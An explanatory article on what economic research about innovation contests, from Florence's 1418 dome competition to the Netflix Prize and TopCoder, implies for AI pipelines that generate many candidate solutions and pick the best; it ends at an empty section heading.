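# What innovation contests teach about AI systems that generate many candidate solutions

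## What is an innovation contest, and how is an AI pipeline like one?

In an innovation contest, an organisation publishes a problem, many people or teams work on it separately, and the best solution earns a prize. The builders of Florence's cathedral held one as early as 1418. Developers of AI systems now do something similar when they have a model attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times and keep the attempt that looks best. Economists and management researchers have spent decades studying how contests succeed and fail, and some of their findings also apply to the AI version.

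The *seeker* is the organisation that poses the problem and chooses among the entries. An *entrant* is whoever submits an entry, whether a person, a team or somebody operating an AI system. A *candidate* is one proposed solution, no matter who or what made it. The *pool size*, N, is the number of candidates the seeker chooses from.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, point out that the seeker in a contest wants one excellent entry and hardly cares about the average. In their example, a research department would prefer 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 101 good ones. A sales department would want the reverse, because its results depend on the total.

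### Florence, Goldcorp and Netflix

Florence's cathedral was designed to carry the widest and tallest dome in the world, but in 1418 nobody knew how to build it. On 19 August that year, the office in charge of construction announced a competition for a model, with a prize that National Geographic puts at 200 gold florins. The office received more than a dozen proposals, according to *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), and deliberated for more than a year.

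The office's records, indexed by the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, show some of what it spent on the deliberation. The office paid several goldsmiths and woodworkers for their models. It appointed masters to check whether Filippo Brunelleschi's model was feasible, and bought bricks and mortar to build it. In December 1419 it paid for a brick model laid without any supporting frame, with Brunelleschi and the sculptor Donatello among the payees. Building without a frame was central to Brunelleschi's proposal. IMSS's *Filippo Brunelleschi*, a page from the Florentine science museum, describes his plan to raise the dome without wooden centering, the temporary timber structure that normally supports masonry until it can support itself.

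Brunelleschi won in 1420. The office also appointed his rival Lorenzo Ghiberti to supervise the construction alongside him, according to the Italian Art Society's *Florence is dominated by the silhouette of its cathedral dome* (2017). Boudreau and colleagues call Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, an unexpected source. That gives the open call slightly too much credit, since the same records show that the office paid him for drawings of the dome in May 1417, more than a year before the competition.

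Goldcorp, a Canadian mining company, had a poorly performing mine in Ontario, and its geologists could not reliably say where the gold lay. In 2000 it put its geological data on the web and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best methods and estimates (Business Week, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Go for the Gold!* (2007), reported $575,000). Boudreau and colleagues report more than 1,400 participants and 44 new productive targets. The entries were estimates on paper that only drilling could confirm. The company drilled successfully at four of the top five winners' sites, according to Northern Ontario Business' *Investment broker turned CEO charting new course for Goldcorp*.

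Evaluation seems to take much less work in the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 the film-rental company offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. Under the published rules (Netflix, 2006), teams trained their software on more than 100 million ratings and uploaded predictions for another 2.8 million that they could not see. A server compared the predictions with the true ratings and computed an error score. An automatic check like this, which accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, is called a *verifier*. Test suites for computer programs, proof checkers and AI graders are also verifiers.

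Netflix had randomly split the hidden ratings into two sets without telling the teams which rating was in which set. It published each team's score on the "quiz" set but kept the score on the "test" set secret. The test set was a *holdout*, which is data kept out of the search and used only to check the final choice. A holdout helps because a team that sees a score after every upload can drift towards methods that happen to do well on those particular ratings.

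Netflix decided the prize on the holdout, a hidden test set. On the public quiz set, a team called The Ensemble finished slightly ahead, with a 10.10% improvement against 10.09% for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos (KDnuggets, 2009). The two tied on the test set, according to Fortune's *Box Office Boffo for Brainiacs* (2009), and BellKor won the million dollars because it had submitted first. Feuerverger (2012) gives the winning entry's error as 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set, which correspond to improvements of 10.09% and 10.06%. After the server scored the entries, internal and external judges needed several weeks to validate the winner, Netflix reported. Under the rules, they had to confirm that the team's code could have produced its predictions.

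Boudreau and colleagues count 5,169 individuals and teams that submitted something to Netflix. Whether a seeker should want so many depends on two opposing effects. The *parallel path effect* is the rise in the expected best result that comes from adding independent attempts, since more people trying different routes makes it more likely that at least one finds something exceptional. The *incentive effect* is the change in each entrant's effort when the number of rivals changes. In a large contest, effort usually falls as rivals are added, because each new rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning the prize. Boudreau and colleagues found both effects in software contests on the platform TopCoder.

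### A model that writes 1,000 programs

Now replace the entrants with a language model, an AI system that produces text or code piece by piece. It picks each piece partly at random, so the same request yields a different program each time. Suppose a company needs one program for a difficult task and has the model write 1,000 candidates. The company is the seeker, and N is 1,000. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

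Many of the 1,000 programs do the same thing with different code. The company runs them all on the same inputs, groups those with identical outputs, and keeps one from each group, which leaves 300. The next step is *screening*, a quick first check that removes candidates before a more demanding evaluation. The company tries the 300 on a few worked examples that came with the task.

Suppose 4 of the 300 programs are correct and pass. With so few examples, some wrong programs pass too. The share of wrong candidates that a check accepts is its *false positive rate*. At a rate of 5%, about 15 of the 296 wrong programs pass, leaving the company with about 19 programs. Most of these are wrong, even at this low rate, because there were so many more wrong candidates than correct ones to begin with.

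A judge then has to examine the 19 programs properly. The judge could be a larger test suite, an engineer who reads the code, or a second AI model that grades it. *Judge accuracy*, written with the Greek letter ρ (rho), is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality of the candidates. At 1 the scores track quality perfectly, and at 0 choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. *Crowding* occurs when so many entries arrive that each gets less of the evaluators' attention. An engineer with three hours can give each of the 19 programs a little over nine minutes. If 190 programs had survived the screen, each would get less than one minute.

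Finally, the company picks the program with the highest score. If that program is one of the 15 wrong ones, or is correct but worse than another in the pool, the company has made a *selection error*. Engineers call the general method *best-of-N*, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one that a judge or verifier ranks highest. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) divides selection methods into those that run the candidates on test inputs and those that use a trained model to score the code without running it.

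Real pipelines follow these steps closely. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming competition for school pupils that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote up to 5,000 programs for each subtask, a graded part of a problem. The pipeline discarded programs that did not compile, ran the rest on 100 test inputs that the model had helped to generate, and grouped programs with identical outputs. An AI judge then compared one program from each group with those of ten randomly chosen groups, and the pipeline gave the groups with the most wins priority for submission. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an earlier olympiad pipeline from OpenAI that also grouped programs by their outputs,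 scored the groups and submitted up to 50 programs.

Samadi and colleagues' pipeline scored 446.75 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal. With a smaller pool of 50 candidates per subtask, it scored 332.27. But as the pool grew, the gap widened between the submitted score and the score the pipeline could have achieved with unlimited submissions. The selection steps were missing good programs that the model had generated.

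Newer systems use fewer candidates. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates up to 200 programs, submits ten dissimilar ones, and feeds their scores back to the model before the next round. Five rounds produce at most 1,000 candidates per problem. A version adapted to the 2026 olympiad scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run, above the top human contestant's 498.27. The returned scores guide the model's next attempts, roughly as the quiz scores guided the Netflix teams.

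### Effort, blind spots and cost

Innovation contests and AI pipelines both generate many attempts, select one or a few, and require resources to evaluate them. In the AI case, it is easy to underestimate how much evaluation requires. For Samadi and colleagues, the tournament that ranked the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), roughly as many as writing the programs did. The burden is greater when people do the judging. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, argue that AI sharply increases the number of ideas a firm has to assess, and that overloaded evaluators fall back on rules of thumb that count against novel ideas.

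The incentive effect does not apply to an AI pipeline. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, an entrant's result depends on expertise, effort and luck, and each entrant makes less effort when there are more rivals. A language model is not competing for a prize, so adding candidates does not by itself reduce the effort put into each one. A fixed computing budget can have a similar effect, because doubling the number of candidates halves the computing available for each. Samadi and colleagues found that three of their four models scored higher the longer they could reason, up to the limits tested. But the operator of a pipeline can set this trade-off directly, while a contest organiser cannot dictate how hard entrants work.

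Shared blind spots are a more serious difference, because the parallel path effect depends on independent attempts. Contest entrants have different training and habits, and Terwiesch and Xu's whole case for large contests rests on the resulting variety of solutions. Samples from one model all come from the same source. De Freitas and colleagues describe separate sessions with a model as draws from one centralised distribution, whose outputs cluster even when the user rewords the request. The amount of duplication has to be measured, but the olympiad work gives some indication of its consequences. Samadi and colleagues tried submitting programs from the largest groups first, on the theory that a program is probably right if many samples agree on it. This scored 299.87, while picking programs at random scored 300.10. On problems the model seldom solves, agreement between its samples is poor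 evidence of correctness, because the samples in a large group may all have made the same mistake.

Candidates from a model are also cheap, and the operator pays for all of them, whereas contest entrants usually bear the cost of their own failures. Florence was an exception, since it paid for many of the entrants' models. Terwiesch and Xu describe InnoCentive, a company that runs contests for industrial clients and had 95,000 registered scientists at the time. Only some of them would start on a given problem, and fewer would submit a solution. The client paid only for a solution it wanted, typically $10,000 to $50,000. Entrants therefore do some rough screening themselves by deciding whether their work is worth submitting, while a model's raw samples have had no such screening. A contest organiser worries about attracting enough serious entries, but a pipeline's operator can generate almost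 any number of candidates for the price of the computing and is more likely to lack ways to tell the good ones from the bad.

### Three settings

Evidence about contests therefore applies differently to three settings. When people compete without AI, both the parallel path effect and the incentive effect operate, and each entry takes real work. When people compete with AI help, they still want the prize and can give up, but each entry takes much less work. Their entries may also become more alike if they rely on the same few models. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which widespread use of generative AI narrows the range of solutions explored across an industry even as individuals become more productive. When one system chooses among its own outputs, as in the olympiad pipelines, there are no entrants to discourage, every candidate can have the same blind spots, and a single model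 may both write and judge the candidates.

Some studies combine these settings. For *The Crowdless Future*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) ran a contest for sustainable business ideas that drew 125 human solvers, and compared their entries with solutions that the researchers had produced by prompting an AI model. They then recruited 300 outside evaluators, who each judged 13 of the 234 solutions, for a total of 3,900 judgements, or about 17 per solution. Because the researchers prompting the model were not competing, the study can compare a crowd with a guided model but cannot show how entrants behave when they use the model themselves.

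## Do more entrants produce a better winning entry?

Netflix let anyone compete. Most economists who had modelled research contests by then would have advised against this, and some had concluded that two competitors was ideal. Later work made a good case for large contests too. Much of the disagreement is about whether an extra entrant adds anything that the existing entrants could not produce by working harder.

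### The case for two entrants

In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) explains that ordinary research contracts are hard to enforce because the buyer cannot observe a researcher's effort and no court can verify the quality of the result. A contest avoids this problem because the sponsor commits to a fixed prize in advance. But in Taylor's model, each researcher works less as the number of contestants grows, so free entry is not the best policy.

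If two equally good entrants compete for a $10,000 prize, each wins $5,000 on average, which justifies a good deal of work. With 100 equally good entrants, the average falls to $100.

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, let competitors differ in ability and still found that two is the best number for a large class of contests. Two are enough to keep each other working, and each has a decent chance of winning. A third adds its own start-up costs and, if the sponsor chose the first two well, is less efficient than they are. To help the sponsor choose well, Fullerton and McAfee propose auctioning the places. Che and Gale (2003) also found that two is best, in a model where a firm's spending determines the quality of its work and luck plays no part.

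### The case for many

Terwiesch and Xu argue that the answer depends on the kind of project. In an expertise-based project, such as the routine engineering needed to adapt a production process to a new site, skill and effort decide the result. In an ideation project, such as designing the next generation of binder, the entrants are equally able but cannot know what the contest's sponsor will like. In a trial-and-error project, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, the goal is clear but nobody can predict what will work, so entrants have to run experiments and submit their best result.

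The reason an extra entrant helps varies with the type of project. On an expertise-based project, the newcomer may be more skilled than anyone who has entered so far. On an ideation project, the newcomer adds another guess at what the seeker will like. On a trial-and-error project, the newcomer only adds experiments that the existing entrants could have run themselves.

Each entrant's effort falls as more entrants join. In Terwiesch and Xu's formulas for ideation and trial-and-error projects, it is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of entrants. This ratio is 0.25 for two entrants, 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for 100, so an entrant in a field of 100 does about 4% of the work they would do against a single rival. Total effort on the same scale rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, so 100 entrants together do only about twice as much work as two.

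Terwiesch and Xu find that a contest organizer who cares only about the best entry should always let anyone enter ideation and trial-and-error projects. For expertise-based projects, whether to do so depends on how widely skill varies compared with how much effort improves an entry.

The advantage can be small, though, and it is weakest when entrants are interchangeable. On a trial-and-error project, only the total number of experiments matters, and doubling it raises the expected best result by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results spread around their average). So in the model, going from two entrants to an unlimited number gains the seeker about half a standard deviation at most. If the seeker has to pay to recruit each additional entrant, the ideal number becomes finite, and the expense of reading each entry would have the same effect. Terwiesch and Xu also note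 that a seeker can run trial-and-error experiments in-house, so a contest is worthwhile only if outsiders can run them more cheaply.

### Strong entrants may try harder

Terwiesch and Xu claimed that every entrant puts in less effort when rivals join. Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018), in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found mistakes in the mathematics behind that claim for expertise-based projects. In their corrected analysis, an entrant's effort depends on the chance of winning, which falls as rivals join, and on the likely quality of the runner-up if the entrant wins, which rises. A strong entrant who could have beaten one rival comfortably has to work harder to beat the best of ten.

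A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose entrants' productivity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and measure effort in units of the prize divided by the cost of effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho's formula for effort then reduces to (n − 1)/n multiplied by the entrant's productivity to the power n − 1. Adding a third entrant to a contest of two raises effort among entrants with productivity above 0.75 and lowers it among those below. For example, effort falls from 0.25 to 0.17 for an entrant with a productivity of 0.5, and rises from 0.48 to 0.60 for one at 0.95.

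The group of entrants who work harder when a rival joins shrinks quickly as the field grows. In the same example, when a 21st entrant joins a field of 20, only people with a productivity above 0.9975 work harder. The entrant at 0.95 worked harder against two rivals than against one, but in this larger field that entrant's effort has dropped to 0.36. The threshold would be different for other distributions of skill.

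The correction favours open contests because the strongest entrants are the most likely to win. Terwiesch and Xu had found that free entry benefited the seeker on expertise-based projects when the measure of variation in skill was at least half the measure of the return on effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho show the seeker's profit still rising with the number of entrants when that ratio is only 0.3. They also found that an entrant who is far ahead of the others may put in less effort, expecting to win anyway.

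### The best of N draws

We can isolate the parallel path effect by ignoring effort and treating each candidate's quality as an independent random draw. The table shows how good the best candidate is likely to be for four distributions, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Pool size (N) | Uniform (hard ceiling) | Normal (bell curve) | Gumbel | Pareto (power law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
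| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.59 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 5.39 | 13.91 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 7.18 | 31.96 |

In the normal column, the expected best of ten candidates is 1.54 standard deviations above average. The next 90 candidates add 0.97, the next 900 add 0.73, and the next 9,000 add 0.61. The tenfold increase from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 improves the expected best by about a fifth.

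A new candidate is useful only if it beats all the earlier ones. The chance that candidate number 1,001 does so is 1 in 1,001, whatever the distribution of quality, but the size of the improvement depends on the distribution. With a normal distribution, improvements gradually get smaller. With a uniform distribution, where quality has a hard ceiling, they shrink almost to nothing, and there is hardly any point in going beyond 100 candidates.

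The gain from a larger pool also depends on how fat the distribution's tails are, since fatter tails make extreme results more common. Under the Gumbel distribution, which Terwiesch and Xu use for luck, every tenfold increase in the pool adds the same 1.80 standard deviations. Under a power law, each tenfold increase adds more than the last (the table uses a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3). Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, note that heavy tails are common in the sales of creative and innovative products. A seeker looking for a hit product may therefore have more reason to collect thousands of ideas than one looking for a slightly more efficient pump.

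Averages are not much help for tasks that have only right and wrong answers. If each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, a pool of 100 contains a correct one about 10% of the time, a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and a pool of 10,000 almost always. Adding candidates therefore helps a lot until the pool is almost certain to contain a correct answer, after which it adds almost nothing.

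All these figures assume that the draws are independent. They also describe the best candidate in the pool, which an inaccurate judge may fail to pick.

### What happened in TopCoder's rooms

The software platform TopCoder came close to running an experiment that would test the theory. Several hundred programmers signed up for each of its roughly weekly events, and the company split them into rooms of no more than 20. Everyone in a division had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. But programmers competed mainly against others in their room, because their rank within it determined public recognition and any cash prizes. So groups of different sizes worked on identical problems at the same time.

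Boudreau and colleagues analysed 9,661 of these contests from 2001 to 2007, counting one room's work on one problem as a contest. The contests covered 645 problems, all from the platform's higher-skilled division. Room sizes varied for reasons that had little to do with the contests. Turnout was seldom a multiple of 20, and some people who registered did not show up. They had seen neither the problems nor the list of their rivals, so they were not avoiding a hard problem or strong rivals.

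A test suite with hundreds of cases checked each program, and a correct program earned more points the faster its author finished it. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms of competitors who worked on the same problem, adjusting for their skill ratings. The table shows how many points scores rose or fell with each added competitor. The average score in a room was about 283.

| Effect of one more competitor | Average score | Winning score |
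|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.63 | −0.88 |
| Problems from a single domain | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Problems that combine domains | −2.32 | +2.19 |

The average score fell, as expected from the incentive effect. The winning score also fell, but the drop is too small to distinguish from zero, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

With each added rival, the score at the 90th percentile fell by 9.39 points and the median fell by 1.68. If reduced effort had been the only change, the winning score should have fallen about as much as other high scores. It fell far less, which is consistent with a parallel path effect offsetting most of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because scores cannot go below zero, so weak entrants had less room to fall. The parallel path effect was also small in rooms of this size. If scores are drawn from a normal distribution, going from 15 entrants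 to 20 raises the expected best score by only 0.13 standard deviations.

The data don't measure effort, so something else about rooms with more competitors could have lowered the scores. The challenge phase, in which programmers could win points by finding a flaw in a rival's code, seems to explain little of the drop. More rivals meant more people looking for flaws, but scores from before the challenges fell by almost the same amount, 4.68 points per added competitor.

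In contests without a cash prize, the average score still fell by 5.74 points with each additional competitor, so money does not explain the pattern either. TopCoder's members cared about their public ratings, which some large employers used to screen applicants, and that seems to have been enough to produce an incentive effect.

### Harder-to-predict problems reward more entrants

TopCoder's designers classified problems into 16 domains, such as geometry, sorting and graph theory. About half of the problems belonged to a single domain and had a standard solution. One of these was to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. Of the 264 programs submitted, 82% were correct. Another problem, about three-on-three basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 66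 submitted a program, and 47 of those programs passed.

Boudreau and colleagues treat problems that combine domains as more uncertain, because it is less clear which approach will work or who will find it. Scores varied more on these problems. The top-rated person in the room also seemed less likely to win, by about 7% for each extra domain, though that estimate was not statistically significant.

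On single-domain problems, extra competitors lowered both the average score and the winning score. When everyone knows the method, another attempt adds little, and the drop in competitors' effort outweighs it. On problems that combined domains, the average fell much less and the winning score rose slightly. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that contest organizers should allow unrestricted entry only for highly uncertain problems.

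The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically solid, so the data support the claim that extra rivals do less harm on uncertain problems. The evidence that extra rivals improve results on these problems is weaker. The estimated gain on combined problems is +2.19 points, but the published standard errors imply a margin of nearly 4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero.

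### The strongest entrants respond differently

Körpeoğlu and Cho predict that strong entrants work harder while others give up, a pattern that an average can hide. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) looks for this pattern in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes held between 2005 and 2007. The contests had 2,775 participants, many of whom competed repeatedly. TopCoder assigned them to rooms at random, and the cash winners received an average of $110.

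The researchers estimated how a programmer's score changed when the number of competitors in a room rose from 17 to 19. For the least skilled, the change was close to zero, since they had little chance of winning in either case. Programmers of middling skill scored lower in the larger room, and the loss grew with skill up to a point. Beyond that point the loss shrank, and the most skilled programmers scored higher with the extra rivals. Only about 5% of the observations fell in the skill range where adding competitors raised scores.

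The pattern held for most of the other room sizes the researchers compared, but it disappeared when they started from rooms of 18 or 19. The result also matches an earlier contest model by Moldovanu and Sela, in which the favourites have to work harder to stay ahead when there are more competitors. For a seeker who wants one excellent entry, a positive response from 5% of entrants could outweigh a negative response from most of the others.

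The evidence is mixed on whether more entrants produce a better winning entry. Boudreau and colleagues fitted the Moldovanu and Sela model to their data and simulated rooms of 14 to 25 people. As the rooms grew, the mean score fell by 41 points and the maximum rose by 386. Winning scores in the 2011 study were flat. The difference may partly reflect how the simulation works. It derives scores from skill and incentives, with no allowance for luck, and its maximum seems to describe someone at the very top of the skill range, whom most rooms would not have contained. It also adds up points from three problems, while the 2011 study looked at one problem at a time. The observed scores therefore deserve more weight than the simulated ones as evidence about who wins an ordinary room.

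### One big prize or ten smaller ones

The seeker can also change incentives through the prize. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested this in a 54-hour weekend contest they ran with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher in Baja California, Mexico. Participants designed software to help small clinics and laboratories share expensive medical equipment. The researchers randomly divided 132 participants, some of them teams, into two equal groups. One group competed for a single $15,000 prize, and the other for ten prizes, from $6,000 down to $600, with the same total.

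About a third of each group submitted an entry, so the single prize did not discourage people from entering. Judges who did not know which group an entry came from ranked the single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty. They also ranked them about 15% higher overall, but that difference could have been chance. Graff Zivin and Lyons suggest that people took more risks when only first place paid. Risk-taking helps a seeker who can discard the failures, because it widens the spread of results, which makes the best one better.

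The experiment had only about 40 entries and did not vary the number of rivals. Theory also gives a reason not to generalise from it. Drugov and Ryvkin find that a single prize produces the most total effort when the distribution of luck has thin tails, but that splitting the prize money is better when the tails are heavy. However, a seeker may accept less total effort in return for bolder entries.

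### From rooms of 20 to pools of thousands

Nearly all the TopCoder rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the data don't directly show what happens in contests with thousands of entrants. The straight-line estimate can't be trusted that far, because if every added competitor lowered the average score by 4.63 points, the average would reach zero in a room of about 80. Boudreau and colleagues checked the 2011 result for average scores against some TopCoder contests with fewer than 15 or more than 20 people and found a similar decline, but those contests were still far smaller than a thousand people.

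The platform's test suite could also check the twentieth program as thoroughly as the first, and the highest-scoring program won. The studies therefore measure how the number of entrants affects the quality of the best entry submitted. A seeker whose staff must read every entry could receive a better top entry from a larger field but still choose a worse winner.

The incentive effect disappears when the candidates are samples from a single AI model, and so does the main argument for stopping at two. Sampling then resembles Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error project, run in-house. The total number of experiments in their contest levels off because a fixed prize pays for a limited amount of work, whereas a pipeline's total is limited only by the computing budget. The diminishing returns in the table still apply, and they set in sooner if the samples resemble one another.

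The incentive effect remains for people who enter a contest with AI help, but their costs change. Terwiesch and Xu's formulas suggest that if the fixed cost of taking part fell to a hundredth of what it was, a trial-and-error contest could attract about ten times as many people. An ideation contest in which luck matters more than effort could attract about a hundred times as many. The seeker would receive more entries, but each entrant would have less reason to work on any one entry.

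If each experiment costs a hundredth as much, entrants on a trial-and-error project run 100 times as many in total, even if nobody new joins. In the model, this raises the expected best result by about 3.6 standard deviations, while unlimited entry could add only half a standard deviation. A seeker with such a problem would gain far more from a few entrants with powerful tools than from a crowd.

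## How many of the entries in a large pool are really different?

The table of expected maxima assumes that every candidate is an independent draw. If a pool of 1,000 contains only 100 distinct candidates and nine copies of each, its expected best on a normal distribution is 2.51 standard deviations above average, the figure for 100 draws, instead of 3.24. The 900 copies add to the reviewers' reading without raising the expected best.

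Exact copies are the least troublesome duplicates, because software can find many of them, as the olympiad pipelines did by comparing outputs.

Candidates that share an approach are harder to spot because they differ in detail, but they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the approach accounts for half of the variation in quality, and all 1,000 candidates take the same one. The expected quality of the best candidate drops to 2.29 standard deviations above average, about the same as for the best of 55 independent candidates.

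Candidates can also share an error even when they look quite different, which may be why agreement among the olympiad programs predicted correctness so poorly. Most research on variety compares the wording or topic of ideas, which can detect shared approaches but reveals little about shared errors.

### Estimating how many ideas there are

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, looked for repetition in 1,368 ideas from five groups of students. Four groups worked on broad briefs, such as new ventures or physical products aimed at college students and costing under $50. The fifth worked on classroom technologies. Each student typically contributed five ideas without seeing anyone else's.

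To find duplicates, having three raters compare every pair of ideas in all five sets would have taken about 2,500 hours, since one set of 290 ideas contains 41,905 pairs. Kornish and Ulrich instead gave each rater a list of 68 to 85 ideas. The rater grouped the similar ones, then marked any that were identical or nearly so. The researchers collected 230 responses, enough for each pair to appear on about four lists. They counted two ideas as identical if at least 70% of the raters who saw both said so. By that standard, 93% to 96% of the ideas in the four broad sets were distinct, as were 87% of the classroom technologies.

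To estimate how many ideas the students had not yet found, Kornish and Ulrich borrowed the capture-recapture method from wildlife ecology. An ecologist catches fish, releases them, and counts how often the same fish turn up again. Frequent recaptures suggest a small population. For ideas, let T be the number of possible ideas and let a = 1/T. If all ideas are equally likely, the chance that the next one is new after n draws is e^(−an). Adding up those chances gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

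u(n) = (1/a)(1 − e^(−an))

If T is 1,000, then 1,000 draws produce about 632 distinct ideas and 5,000 draws produce about 993. The last 4,000 draws add only about 361 ideas, and by the end fewer than one draw in 100 produces a new idea.

A seeker can also estimate T by counting the distinct ideas in a sample and solving the formula for T. The estimate is 966 if 95 of the first 100 ideas are distinct, but 466 if only 90 are. Because five more duplicates roughly halve the result, small samples give only a rough estimate. Kornish and Ulrich's estimates ranged from 1,103 ideas for classroom technologies to 2,735 for web-based products, and the 95% interval for web-based products ran from 1,493 to 4,762.

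The definition of a duplicate matters just as much. When the researchers required only 50% of raters to agree that ideas were duplicates, the share of distinct classroom ideas fell from 87% to 69%. Putting that lower count into the formula gives about 400 possible ideas instead of 1,103. With an even looser definition, which grouped ideas by general category, one set of 290 product ideas formed 88 clusters out of an estimated 103. The students had already found most of the categories, even though they could have kept producing new ideas for a long time.

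### When a few ideas dominate

The formula's weakest assumption is that all ideas are equally likely. In practice some ideas are more common than others, so duplicates appear sooner and the formula underestimates T. When Kornish and Ulrich used the frequencies they had observed instead, their estimates rose by only 4% to 10%. Apparently some of the students' ideas were not much more common than others, although this correction cannot account for ideas so rare that nobody submitted them.

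The error can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 ideas are possible, but ten favourites take up half of all draws. Then 1,000 draws produce about 403 distinct ideas, instead of the 632 expected if all ideas were equally likely. A seeker who applied the formula to 403 would conclude that only about 450 ideas existed, and might stop looking with more than half of the 1,000 undiscovered.

Language models' responses can be more lopsided than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The models also produced 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, but most were rare.

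### Unusual ideas were not usually better

Kornish and Ulrich found no evidence that unusual ideas were more valuable, judging by the ratings that students gave one another's ideas on a ten-point scale. They ran two tests on each of five sets of ideas. In five of the ten tests, ideas with more similar ideas in the set scored higher, and in none did they score significantly lower. The effects were tiny, and in the set with the strongest one, each additional similar idea went with a rating about 0.06 points higher. They suggest that repetition may be a sign of a strongly felt need.

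Students may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern among potential customers in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI-generated one, the less willing potential customers were to buy the product.

Variety across the pool is useful because it widens the search, but a bonus for each unusual entry would partly reward entrants for being odd. If 20 entrants propose the same thing, the seeker can set aside 19 of the entries as copies but still has good reason to look closely at the remaining one.

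### How alike are AI-generated ideas?

Most studies measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 when the texts are unrelated and 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, on the brief for college products under $50. The average similarity between ideas was 0.377 with a basic prompt, compared with 0.243 for students. The researchers used capture-recapture to estimate that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas. This estimate isn't comparable with the roughly 2,100 that Kornish and Ulrich estimated for students with nearly the same brief. Meincke and colleagues counted ideas as duplicates only if their similarity reached 0.8, and they used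 no human raters. GPT-4 also had access to its earlier ideas while writing new ones, so the draws were not independent.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 student ideas from 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. The average similarity between ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 to 0.43 for the model. When the researchers had an AI model rephrase all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so writing style explains little of it. Even so, GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 ideas that potential customers were most willing to buy, because the higher average quality of its ideas more than made up for their lower variety.

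Embeddings can still exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than a model's. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example in which two human suggestions about eating more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71. The researchers instead sorted fitness-product ideas by health goal, psychological need and type of product. With ten ideas each, 99 people covered 208 combinations of these categories, and 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, covered 89. An embedding measure made this gap look two to three times larger.

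Within a session, GPT-4o moved on to new categories as quickly as a person did, but its sessions all started with similar ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. Deng and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in August 2026, and the first ideas of ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories, so more capable models don't necessarily start from more varied ideas.

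Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a range of open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style of answer, they would all have come from one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would include about 22 models, so the models' answers are far from completely mixed.

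Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the original study's benchmark. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as convergence and compared their results with answers to unrelated questions, which almost never score that high. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same question pass 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time even when they express different ideas. In the original study, 61% of all same-question pairs passed 0.8, so some convergence remains. Neither study shows whether people's answers would converge less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

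### The crowd against GPT-4

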